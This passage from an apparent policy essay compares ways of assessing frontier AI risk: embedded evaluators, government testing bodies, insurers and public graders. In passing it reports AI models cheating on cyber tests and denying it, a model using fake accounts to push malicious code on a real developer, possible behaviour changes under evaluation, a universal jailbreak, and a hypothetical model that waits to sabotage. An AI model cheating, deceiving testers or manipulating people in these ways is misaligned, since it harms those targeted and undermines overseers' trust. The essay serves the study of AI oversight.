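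Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closest to placing non-profit evaluators inside the developer. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) describes their access as similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. In November, OpenAI announced narrower pilots with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research describes its terms in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in public statements, and Transluce describes its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

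| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Risk assessments, using internal tools | Whether models subvert oversight in training, tests and internal use, and whether anyone could detect it | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |
| Staff | Six | Six | A team that OpenAI must approve |
| Duration | Ongoing, under Amodei's pledge | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
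| Publication | METR publishes; Anthropic has no veto | Two public reports | A public report on released models only |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require it within set categories, and decides what falls within them | OpenAI can request it for confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request it for non-public information |

METR will also work at OpenAI, looking for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run to date (training in which a model learns from rewards for its actions). METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire's findings, by contrast, are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work, and it is hard to see Goodfire as an interpreter for the public on these terms.

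OpenAI's terms have become more generous in one important respect. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from OpenAI's earlier contracts with outside testers, who needed its written approval to publish anything and had to keep the contract terms confidential. A tester could therefore neither publish a disputed finding nor explain to readers why it was missing. Apollo and Transluce can now tell readers how redactions affected their conclusions, but OpenAI can still ask assessors to delay publication, which matters because a new model may replace the one in the report within months.

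The new terms restrict evaluators most where the case for embedding them is strongest. Apollo favors working inside a company mainly because serious problems can arise in models the public never sees. Transluce will examine at least one such model, but it cannot publish results about any model that OpenAI uses only internally. Transluce's complete findings will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee may act on them, but outsiders won't know what it received.

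Apollo can publish something it learned in conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo establishes it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was off for a week. Apollo could look for the gap in the logs and report it if it found one. If Apollo couldn't access the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI to confirm the story. If OpenAI declined, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

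There is a reasonable case for the rule, because engineers misremember things and a casual remark can look like an official admission once it appears in a report. But asking for confirmation tells OpenAI what somebody said, and in a small team that may be enough to work out who said it. The restrictions on the conversations themselves make this worse. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Apollo's staff can speak freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, and that if anyone else approaches them, they must involve OpenAI before the discussion becomes substantive. An employee with a serious complaint about management would be unwise to raise it this way.

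Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that employees "help you find your blind spots", and complained that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce acknowledges that its own access is not comparable to an employee's.

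Transluce will report the conditions of its pilot using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations. AEF-1 sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including independence, access and transparency. If every embedded evaluator reported against the same list, a reader could compare two reports and see that one team chose its own tests while the other worked from the developer's selection. However, the standard can't make a developer agree to better conditions, and reporting that evidence is missing doesn't supply it.

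The developer also largely controls how long the arrangement lasts. OpenAI's pilots with Apollo and Transluce expire automatically. Transluce and OpenAI plan a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not finalised the details, so OpenAI may decide how much access to grant for it after reading Transluce's findings from the pilot. This puts Transluce in much the same position as a paid verifier hoping to renew its contract. Anthropic's commitment to METR has no announced end, but the blogger Gyges (2026) objects in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has there. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job and too close socially to Anthropic's staff.

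### The comparison with bank examiners

Amodei's essay and Anthropic's later announcement both compare embedded evaluators with bank examiners, some of whom work full-time inside the largest American banks. The comparison makes the evaluators' legal position look stronger than it is. Federal law lets examiners inspect all of a bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and obstructing them is a crime. The agencies that employ them can order a bank to change its practices, fine it, and remove its managers. A bank cannot pick its examiners, narrow the scope of their work, or make them leave. Senior examiners must wait a year before taking a job at a bank they have overseen.

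An embedded evaluator has none of these powers. If OpenAI refuses Transluce's request for more access, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, and it can publish the refusal. It cannot compel anyone to hand over a document. OpenAI's protocol does include cooling-off periods, but they are terms of a voluntary programme that OpenAI designed.

The history of bank supervision also suggests that legal powers may not be enough. In 2009 William Dudley, the new president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had done so little about the dangers that led to the financial crisis. Beim and a small team interviewed about two dozen people, most of them Fed staff. He reported that supervisors deferred too much to the banks, so they looked less hard for problems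 and followed them up less forcefully. He also found that staff were afraid to contradict their superiors and that the search for consensus weakened their findings. One employee said they had seen capture set in within three weeks of starting the job.

These examiners had no fees to lose and didn't have to worry that a bank would end their access. The problems Beim described came from daily contact with the banks and from the culture of the supervisor's own office. Embedded evaluators will have the same daily contact with the developer, and many already belong to the same professional community as the people they assess.

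Beim recommended hiring independent-minded experts and encouraging them to speak up, even if some proved disruptive. The New York Fed reorganised its supervision in 2011 and hired more specialists. One was Carmen Segarra, a lawyer assigned to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. Her superiors disagreed, and the Fed dismissed her in May 2012 after about seven months. She had secretly recorded some 46 hours of meetings, and ProPublica and the radio programme *This American Life* published extracts in 2014. In them, examiners worried about a Goldman deal in private and then raised it only gently with the bank. The New York Fed denied that it had dismissed her for her findings, and a judge threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without a trial. The recordings resemble what Beim had described three years earlier, though Segarra's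 case doesn't prove that the reforms failed.

The reorganisation also had a drawback. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades by its Chief Investment Office. About 110 examiners from the New York Fed and another agency worked inside the bank at the time. The Federal Reserve's inspector general later found that New York Fed staff had identified risks in that office years before and recommended examining it, but the examination never took place. The inspector general partly blamed staff turnover during the 2011 reorganisation, because people who knew about the office had moved on. Rotating evaluators between developers would protect them from growing too close to one company, but it would also lose this kind of knowledge. A team of six would have to choose very carefully what to examine, since even 110 people can overlook a single office.

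Embedded evaluators can publish, which gives them one advantage over bank examiners, whose reports and ratings are confidential by law. The public read Beim's report only because a commission investigating the crisis released it in 2011, and heard Segarra's meetings only because she had recorded them. METR, by contrast, could say at the top of its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers therefore knew how much of the argument they were taking on trust, though they still couldn't see the evidence.

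Publishing findings can make up for an evaluator's lack of legal powers only if someone outside the company acts on those findings, for instance by refusing to buy a model or opening an investigation. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators' funding, access and independence. The largest difference between these evaluators and bank examiners is that the developer can end the arrangement. A law giving evaluators a right of access would remove that power. But if the law also imposed the secrecy of bank supervision, the public could not tell if evaluators became as deferential as the New York Fed's supervisors did.

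## The case for government testing bodies

A legislature could give embedded evaluators a right of access, but it might prefer to give that right to a public body and have officials do the testing. Governments already assess aircraft and nuclear plants this way. The main candidates for AI are the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the European Union's AI Office.

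### What a public body can offer

Only the state can make a developer hand over a model and punish it for refusing. Private firms and non-profits have to rely on a contract or a right granted by a legislature. The power to compel access matters most for models that a company uses only internally. It also means that a developer cannot respond to a harsh report on one model by denying the assessor access to the next.

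Officials can also use classified information about threats. To judge whether a model would help someone attack a power grid, a tester needs to know how the grid is defended and what hostile states have already tried, and intelligence agencies hold much of that knowledge. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues list access to classified information among the main strengths of public institutes, along with security and independence from developers. But they warn against exaggerating the need for clearances. Much of the work on biological risk needs none, because a tester can learn a lot from how well a model troubleshoots ordinary laboratory work.

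A government testing body funded by taxpayers has no client to lose. Because it answers to elected officials, it also has a better claim than a verifier hired by the developer to decide how much risk is acceptable. According to Thurnherr and colleagues, the drawbacks are that public testing is expensive and does little to help independent evaluators grow.

### Which assessments need a public body

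Few people want officials to do all the assessing. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) proposes three steps for dividing the work.

Policymakers start by judging how critical an assessment is. That depends on how severe the risk is, how well it is understood, how hard it is to verify the developer's claims, and how sensitive the information is. Critical assessments should be done by a public body or by auditors it appoints. Developers should choose their own auditors only where the risks are well understood and the tests are standardised.

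The next step is to ask who has the staff, skills and access for the job, or could build them efficiently. Private firms are the better choice when many assessments are needed and the work doesn't require sensitive information. Finally, policymakers choose the type of assessor best suited to the answers from the first two steps. For example, a private firm could run a multiple-choice biology test through a model's public interface. If testing whether the model can help with biological weapons requires access to its internal workings, a public body or its appointed experts should do it.

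Stein and colleagues derived these steps from nine systems of oversight. Eight are American and cover civil aircraft, medical software, radio devices, companies' annual reports, financial securities, and the cybersecurity of nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms. Public bodies tended to do more of the work where the risks were critical and a few companies dominated the industry.

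The method gives only a wide range for AI. The longer version of the paper, *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024), averages ratings of each industry's risks and auditing needs on a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Nuclear cybersecurity scores 2.66, aviation 2.43, power grids 1.86 and accounting 1.43. AI could score anywhere from 1.7 to 2.86, a range that includes six of the nine industries. Where AI falls in that range depends mostly on the user's assumption about risk, so someone who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe will conclude that it needs something like nuclear oversight, while someone who doesn't will conclude that it needs much less.

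The method also assumes that existing systems suit their industries. Stein and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether any of the nine works well. Their rating for securities shows why this matters. They rated the potential harm to third parties as "low", based on an entry in the UK's risk register about a technical failure at a bank, although bad credit ratings contributed to the 2008 global financial crisis.

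Public testing could require a large staff. One rough estimate is that if AI proves as critical as nuclear power or aviation, a large jurisdiction would need hundreds of people for auditing, with up to a dozen working on a single threat.

### What the three bodies can demand, test and publish

| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | Nothing; developers agree to give access | Nothing; developers sign agreements | Documents and access to models, including source code |
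| Test | Cyber skills, safeguards, and unauthorised actions by models | Cyber, biological and chemical risks | Compliance with the AI Act, and risks on a European scale |
| Publish | Selected results, including unfavourable ones | Guidance and, recently, evaluations of Chinese models | No duty to publish its evaluations |
| If a model fails | Can advise the developer | Can advise the developer | Can seek restrictions or withdrawal, and the Commission can fine the company |

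The strongest argument for public testing depends on the power to compel developers, and of the three bodies, only the AI Office has it. Under the AI Act, the office can evaluate a general-purpose model, or appoint outside experts to do so, if the developer's documents are not enough to check compliance or if it needs to investigate a serious risk. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are new, so there is little experience to judge them by. The Act also requires the office to protect trade secrets, and the public may learn little from an evaluation that ends without a penalty.

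The UK institute has no such powers, but it has a stronger public record. In July 2026, it reported that all five frontier models it had tested on cyber tasks cheated, and that most would not admit it when asked (Constantin, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, 2026). It has also contradicted a developer in public. In the hacking exercise in which Mythos 5 acted against real people, it used fake accounts to press a software developer into approving malicious code. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they knew they were being evaluated. Readers of Anthropic's account alone might not have known that the explanation was disputed. But the institute was running the exercise when the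 harm occurred, so public testers need supervision too.

CAISI, which began as the US AI Safety Institute, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the US Commerce Department. Its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026), and CAISI has renegotiated its earlier agreements to follow the commerce secretary's directives. The newsletter article *US to evaluate upcoming models* notes that the administration did not disclose the agreements' details or say what it would do if a model tested badly.

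CAISI still publishes advice on method. NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), released in November, covers how to measure what a model adds to a person's abilities. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term President Trump ordered agencies in September to use instead of "AI".) Good guidance of this kind would help every other interpreter, but it doesn't give a hospital or an insurer any information about a particular American model.

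### The disputes of 2026

The first dispute was over GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April. The UK institute found it the most capable model yet on individual cyber tasks. In six hours, the institute's experts also found a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards on a wide range of requests. OpenAI changed the safeguards and said its own outside testers had confirmed that the final version blocked every verified serious cyber jailbreak. But the institute could not check that version properly, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

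OpenAI may well have fixed the problem, but the government's finding covered safeguards that OpenAI had since replaced, and the public had to take OpenAI's word for the ones it used. A legal power to delay the release until the institute had finished testing would have given the public a government finding on those too.

In June, the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that Trump administration officials had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out a new executive order. The story, relayed in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, named Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials responsible. It linked the pause to growing concern that people could misuse advanced models for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A White House spokeswoman said only that the president's AI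 agenda was "a whole-of-government effort". CAISI was expected to keep testing privately.

NIST's list of publications only partly supports that report. CAISI has named only Chinese models in the evaluations it has published since June (GLM-5.2, GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3). It assessed Kimi K3 jointly with the UK institute, in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). CAISI's predecessor and the UK institute published joint tests of American models in late 2024, but the models CAISI named in the year before the reported order were already Chinese, so the order can't be the whole explanation. Chinese developers often release their models' weights publicly, so CAISI can study those models without signing a confidentiality agreement.

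The executive order behind the pause called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that it was still unreleased. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* found that only participating companies would see the details, and the White House declined to tell Axios why.

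The order classifies the process for measuring cyber capabilities. Some secrecy is sensible, because a published test can end up in a model's training data or show attackers what to try. Those risks don't obviously justify hiding the rules on which models qualify, who gets early access or how officials handle conflicts of interest. As of September, the people relying on the assessments did not know these rules, although the companies being assessed did.

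The last dispute began when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK institute. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reported that this had never happened with an Anthropic model. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) described it as Anthropic declining a test. Two weeks later, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold new models from the British until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which Cairncross heads.

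*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports a senior US official's explanation that the companies were American and that the government wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners. Anthropic had said that Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain American organisations and that it was working with the government to widen access, but it would not comment further. If Anthropic was following the government's request, as Politico's reporting suggests, the decision was at least as much the government's as the company's.

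By 11 October the administration had reversed its position, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The next day Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, said he was "very confident" that the institute would be able to test the latest models. But he added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

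In the GPT-5.5 case, a developer released a model before a public body had finished testing it. The other three cases mostly concern what the White House allowed testers to see or publish. Unlike capture, political control can bias a verdict for or against the developer. An administration might play down a weakness in an American model that it wants to export, or be unusually hard on a developer it has quarrelled with, as the current one has with Anthropic over military uses of its models. Because both the pause and the request to withhold models involved the same office, a policy change there could affect testing in two countries.

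CAISI's job also creates a conflict of interest. Its focus areas include supporting the spread of AI through the US economy and encouraging other countries to adopt American AI, according to a NIST presentation (2026). The EU's AI Office likewise both promotes and polices AI in Europe. A finding that a leading American model is unsafe would help CAISI protect the public but make it harder to persuade foreign customers to buy American AI.

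### How public assessors bend

Banking provides unusually good evidence on whether an assessor's position affects its verdicts. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) covers American banks with state charters, many of which are examined by state and federal supervisors in turn, on a schedule fixed by law. Both supervisors apply the same rules and use the same rating scale, from 1 for the soundest banks to 5 for the weakest.

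The rotation let the researchers compare the ratings that the same bank received from each supervisor, in an order neither the bank nor the supervisors had chosen. If banks chose their supervisors, lenient supervisors might attract a different sort of bank, which is the usual problem with comparing assessors.

Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who then partly undid the downgrades by raising ratings more often. Banks also reported worse loans and held more capital under federal supervisors. Strictness isn't always correct, but state leniency was associated with higher bank failure rates and less repayment of government rescue money.

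State supervisors seem to have been more lenient partly because they gave more weight to the local economy and partly because some had fewer resources. Agarwal and colleagues found no support for the idea that these supervisors were protecting their own interests, for instance by keeping future jobs at banks open. CAISI's duty to promote American AI could similarly soften its judgments, even if none of its staff want jobs at AI companies.

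Nobody has run a comparable test on AI. A joint report like the one on Kimi K3 can't show whether British testers are stricter than American ones, because the two teams issue a single verdict. If they assessed the same models separately and recorded their conclusions before comparing them, any consistent difference in strictness would be visible.

Drug regulation offers evidence on how industry funding affects a government agency. By the early 2020s, drug companies' fees paid for about two-thirds of the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) work on human drugs. Critics argue that an agency so dependent on an industry will come to treat it as a customer. A company owes the application fee whether the FDA approves or rejects the drug, so it does not pay directly for a favourable decision. But the fees come with review deadlines, which the agency negotiates with the industry every five years.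 The deadlines are now about ten months for a standard application and six for an urgent one.

The best evidence for a tilt concerns the FDA's review deadlines. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues (2008) found that approvals clustered just before them. Drugs approved in the final two months had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons as drugs approved at other times, although so few drugs were withdrawn that the true figure could have been much lower or higher. FDA staff disputed the data and found no significant link in their own analysis. In 2012, Carpenter and another group of colleagues again found more safety problems among drugs approved just before a deadline, as did Nicholas Downing and colleagues (2017) for drugs approved between 2001 and 2010.

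Comparisons from before and after the fees are more favorable to the FDA. In 2002 the US General Accounting Office, which investigates federal spending for Congress, found that about 3.1% of drugs approved in the eight years before the fees were later withdrawn for safety reasons, against 3.5% in the eight years after. With so few withdrawals, that difference could easily be due to chance. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster approvals had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, and that at most 56,000 had been lost because of drugs that were later withdrawn. These results don't rule out a tilt, since a policy can save lives overall and still lead reviewers to rush some decisions.

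Together, the studies give more reason to worry about deadlines than about fees. Deadlines can cause trouble even when no one pays for the testing. The White House's voluntary window of up to 30 days, which an earlier draft of the order reportedly set at 90, gives testers little time to examine a model, ask for changes and then check them. The UK institute could not complete its check of the changes to GPT-5.5.

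### Political control and public challenge

Defenders of public testing can reply that the public can at least fight political interference, whereas voters have no say over who runs a private verifier such as METR. The dispute over British access supports this reply. Newspapers reported the American request on 24 September, Narayan lobbied against it, and the administration gave way within three weeks. Groups from the left and right have also written to demand the release of the testing framework, according to Semafor.

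The British won because the institute could see that it had not received Mythos 5.1, and its government had a reason to complain and the standing to be heard in Washington. Secret reports are much harder to contest. Suppose CAISI found a serious weakness in an American model, and officials kept quiet because the developer was about to win a large export contract. A leak might reveal that the report existed, as leaks revealed the pause, but opponents could not dispute its reasoning unless someone also leaked the contents. Members of Congress could demand to see it, but they would first have to suspect a problem, and secrecy rules might stop them from telling voters what they had read.

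Governments could publish more without helping attackers. A short public notice could state which model and version the testers examined, which risks they tested for, whether they had enough time and access, and whether the developer fixed what they found. The sensitive methods could stay classified. Currently, anyone can read and criticise CAISI's report on Kimi K3, including the Chinese company that made the model, while an American developer whose tests remain secret can decide how much of the result to tell its customers.

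## The case for insurers, buyers and public critics

Licensed verifiers need developers' fees, embedded evaluators need developers' permission, and officials testing American models have also needed the White House's goodwill. Some people prefer interpreters who don't depend on these. Insurers and corporate buyers lose money when they misjudge a model, so they have a reason to judge it accurately. Journalists, bloggers and the non-profits that grade developers work mostly from public documents, so a developer can take little away from them.

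### Making the interpreter pay for mistakes

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston and a fellow at LawAI, wrote the AI Frontiers essay that criticised developers' freedom to choose their verifiers. He would instead make liability insurance compulsory for frontier developers. The government would set a minimum level of cover and check that insurers could pay. Before agreeing a price, an insurer would study the developer, using its own specialists or an outside evaluator. It could also write safety rules into the policy. It would keep monitoring the developer and reassess it after a big change, such as a new frontier training run or the release of a model's weights. If the developer's model harmed someone who then won in court, the insurer would pay up to the policy's limit.

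Weil argues that an insurer, unlike an auditor, loses money from its own mistakes, even though the developer chooses and pays both. Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of cover. An auditor that charges $2 million for an overgenerous report keeps the fee whatever happens next. An insurer that estimates a 1% chance each year of paying out in full might charge $15 million a year. If the true chance is 4%, it can expect to pay $40 million a year in claims.

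The developer will still prefer the lowest quote, which may come from the insurer that most underestimates the risk. That insurer will eventually lose money and either correct its estimate or leave the market, but the correction may take several large claims.

In practice, the proposal mainly changes who hires the evaluator. One precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, whose safety mark appears on billions of products. Fire insurers backed it when it began in 1894 because they wanted to know which electrical equipment was dangerous. Manufacturers now pay for its tests. Weil thinks this still works because the people who buy a product are usually the people it would hurt, so they insist on proper testing. But a company hacked by a rogue AI model may never have bought anything from the developer, and so may have had no chance to insist on testing.

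American car insurers also fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which publishes crash ratings that anyone can use. An AI developer's premium would be harder for outsiders to use, because it would reflect the insurer's costs as well as the risk, and would cover only harm the developer was legally liable for. Under current American law, according to Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, AI developers are liable only if they skipped a well-established precaution that the victim can prove would have prevented the harm. AI has few well-established precautions, so a dangerous developer could be cheap to insure.

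Insurers can also reduce their losses by making harm harder to prove. *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026) describes cases in which lawyers supplied by cyber insurers kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the hacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. Trout is a research fellow at an AI insurance start-up and generally favours a large role for insurers, so his criticism doesn't come from hostility to them. He wants stronger disclosure rules, and liability for catastrophes that doesn't depend on proving negligence.

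Political support for Weil's position may be growing. In October, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. But more liability would not by itself give the public an interpreter, since an insurer could analyse a developer's documents well and keep the results private. Weil would therefore make insurers disclose their risk assessments and hold them liable for false ones.

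### What a capped insurer has reason to study

Insurers limit what they will pay. If an insurer's cover stops at $1 billion and a disaster causes $50 billion of damage, the insurer bears only 2% of the loss. The rest falls on victims, taxpayers and the developer, to the extent that it can still pay.

If such a disaster has a one in a thousand chance of happening each year, the expected loss is $50 million a year, of which the insurer's share is $1 million. Suppose $5 million of research would show how to halve the risk. The research would save $25 million a year overall but only $500,000 for the insurer, which would need ten years to recover its money and could lose the client long before then. The insurer therefore has little financial reason to pay for the research, and none to find out whether the disaster would cost $5 billion or $500 billion, because it would pay $1 billion either way.

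Trout is more optimistic, and his best example comes from nuclear power. In the 1970s, he writes, insurers estimated that serious incidents happened about once in 400 reactor years, while a government report estimated once in 20,000. The insurers' figure turned out to be the right order of magnitude. Those insurers had capped their exposure too. When Congress set up the American system in 1957, private insurers covered $60 million per plant, while a government study that year estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. So a cap doesn't stop insurers from estimating how often serious incidents happen, which they still have some reason to study, but the example doesn't show that they would also study how bad the worst one could be.

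AI developers' actual cover is much smaller than $1 billion. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, put the limit on specialist AI policies at $25 million to $50 million in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). It put OpenAI's reported cover at roughly $300 million, which is 0.6% of a $50 billion loss. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic has warned prospective investors that a catastrophe could exceed insurers' capacity.

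Weil accepts that premiums won't reflect the most extreme risks, but he argues that the precautions against ordinary losses, such as stronger containment and closer monitoring, are largely the same ones that would prevent a catastrophe. This is convincing for something like the Hugging Face break-in, but less so for a danger that causes no small losses first. If a model behaved well until it could get away with sabotage, it would generate no claims until then, and an insurer relying on past claims would keep lowering the premium.

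Several proposals address the risk that ordinary insurance leaves out. One would make every frontier developer pay a share when any of them causes a catastrophe. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argued that this would give companies a reason to monitor their rivals. *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (2026), by Trout, Rune Kvist and Rajiv Dattani, proposes that developers jointly own an insurer that would enforce standards, review incidents and pay for safety research.

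Rivals would be unusually well-informed assessors. They would also share many assumptions about which risks matter, and an interest in keeping embarrassing findings within the industry. Still, a joint insurer would be more independent than a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent company. Trout expects the largest developers to set up captives if they can't buy cover elsewhere, and he thinks captives are too dependent to act as a check. A law that made insurance compulsory but accepted captives would again let developers employ their own assessors.

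AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* suggests catastrophe bonds. Investors put up money and earn a regular return from the developer, but lose the money if a defined disaster occurs. The return they demanded would give the public a risk estimate made by people with money at stake, though only for the disaster defined in the contract. Trout (2024) instead proposed a government programme that would charge developers a fee for each large training run, based on the computing power used. Officials and independent experts would then have to interpret the disclosures, and would face all the difficulties of government testing.

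### Why many insurers are pulling back

Many insurers would currently prefer not to judge AI risk. According to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by chatbots and AI agents. Another insurer, Mosaic, said the industry sees the technology as too much of a "black box". Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief* reports that new standard forms for excluding AI claims took effect in January 2026. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that filed for exclusions this year, and cites a report in *The Information* that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests.

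Insurers that are allowed to exclude AI claims don't have to, and most existing business policies probably still cover AI by default. But when insurers do refuse to cover AI, they turn away careful and careless companies alike, so their refusals don't help a hospital choose between two AI products.

CSIS applies a checklist of nine criteria that insurers have long used to decide whether they can cover a new kind of risk. Generative AI clearly fails three, because the largest possible loss is too big, nobody knows how often losses will occur, and insurers know far less than their customers do. CSIS considers the lack of information the most basic problem. An insurer can't see which models a customer runs, what it uses them for, or whether the safeguards it describes exist. An insurer also can't count on spreading the risk across many customers if they all run the same model.

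To fix this, CSIS recommends measures including a national database of AI incidents and licensed independent verifiers. This implies that insurers need an interpreter of their own and can't replace the verifiers. They might still be better customers for one than developers are, because a flattering report would cost them money. However, some insurers have preferred lenient credit ratings when investing in bonds.

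Trout thinks that people exaggerate the shortage of data. Anyone with access to an AI system can attack it thousands of times and count the failures, whereas nobody could cheaply rehearse a nuclear accident. Cyber insurers, who had a similar problem, have begun to replace yearly questionnaires with continuous scans of customers' defences. He adds that even crude premiums, based on a company's size and sector, would make reckless growth more expensive. That may be a good reason to require insurance, but two developers of the same size would pay the same premium however differently they behaved, so the premium wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

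### Standards that a buyer can ask for

The start-up where Trout works, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), is trying to supply the missing information. *Underwriting Superintelligence*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with the company, describes its standard, AIUC-1, which covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and risks to society. AIUC's audits combine a review of a company's technical safeguards with red teaming, in which testers attack the system to see what goes wrong.

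Insurers can use test results in place of a claims history. Suppose testers got a customer-service agent to reveal private records in 4 of 1,000 attempts. An insurer could multiply that rate by the number of hostile attempts it expected and by the cost of a leak, which it would know from ordinary data breaches. The estimate would be rough, but it would apply to one product in one use, which is what a buyer such as a hospital needs.

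AIUC writes the standard, audits companies against it and profits from the sale of insurance. How far Weil's argument applies to AIUC depends on what share of each claim AIUC itself pays. If other insurers' capital covers the losses, those insurers have the incentive to be accurate, while AIUC has an incentive to sell policies. AIUC has also donated to AVERI, the auditing non-profit. AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, that AIUC sees the value of auditing for checking compliance with the standards it writes. Both organisations are open about this, but AVERI is still taking money from a firm that will have to follow the rules AVERI is trying to set for AI auditors.

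Brundage expects pressure for audits to come from large corporate customers and investors as well as insurers. Customers have a financial motive, since AI companies cap their liability in contracts and leave businesses that use the models with the remaining risk. A large bank could refuse to sign until it saw an independent report, but a small hospital would have to accept the standard contract unless it negotiated jointly with other buyers.

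American hospitals buy many supplies through group purchasing organisations, which negotiate for them but get much of their income from supplier fees. Pooling buyers' demand would therefore not guarantee an independent assessment of AI models unless the buyers also paid for it. Even then, a hospital would pay to learn whether a model might leak patient records, but probably not whether it could help a stranger make a weapon.

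### Reading the public record

Public critics can look at any risk they like. In his classification of outside assessments, Shlegeris groups AI Lab Watch with the AI Safety Index, published by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), and the ratings of the non-profit SaferAI. All three analyse existing evidence without relying on facts that readers can't see, and make it easy to compare companies. Such critics can also keep working if a developer is unhappy with them. Shlegeris says that losing official relations with developers would set back his own organisation, Redwood Research, but not threaten its existence.

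The FLI index turns documents about AI companies into grades. For the July 2025 edition, staff collected evidence on 33 indicators from public sources and a questionnaire sent to seven companies, then sorted it into six areas. Six outside experts read the evidence and gave each company a letter grade in each area. FLI then converted the letters to numbers on the US grade-point scale, from 4 for an A to 0 for an F, and averaged them.

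Anthropic came first with 2.64, a C+. It earned an A− for both information sharing and governance, but a D for existential safety, which concerns its plans for controlling AI that surpasses humans. No company scored higher than a D in that area. For a reader worried about losing control of AI, the D matters more than the C+. The average also rewards openness itself. If Anthropic had received a C for information sharing, its overall score would have fallen by almost 0.3, even though its models would have been just as dangerous.

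SaferAI is narrower and rates only how well companies are prepared to manage risks. According to the blog post *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, it scores 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from aviation and nuclear safety. Shlegeris points out that grading preparedness is difficult because the grader must predict how AI will develop and which threats will matter, and a company can reject the grade by rejecting the forecast. Assessing present risks is less contentious, but those risks may look minor until shortly before they become severe.

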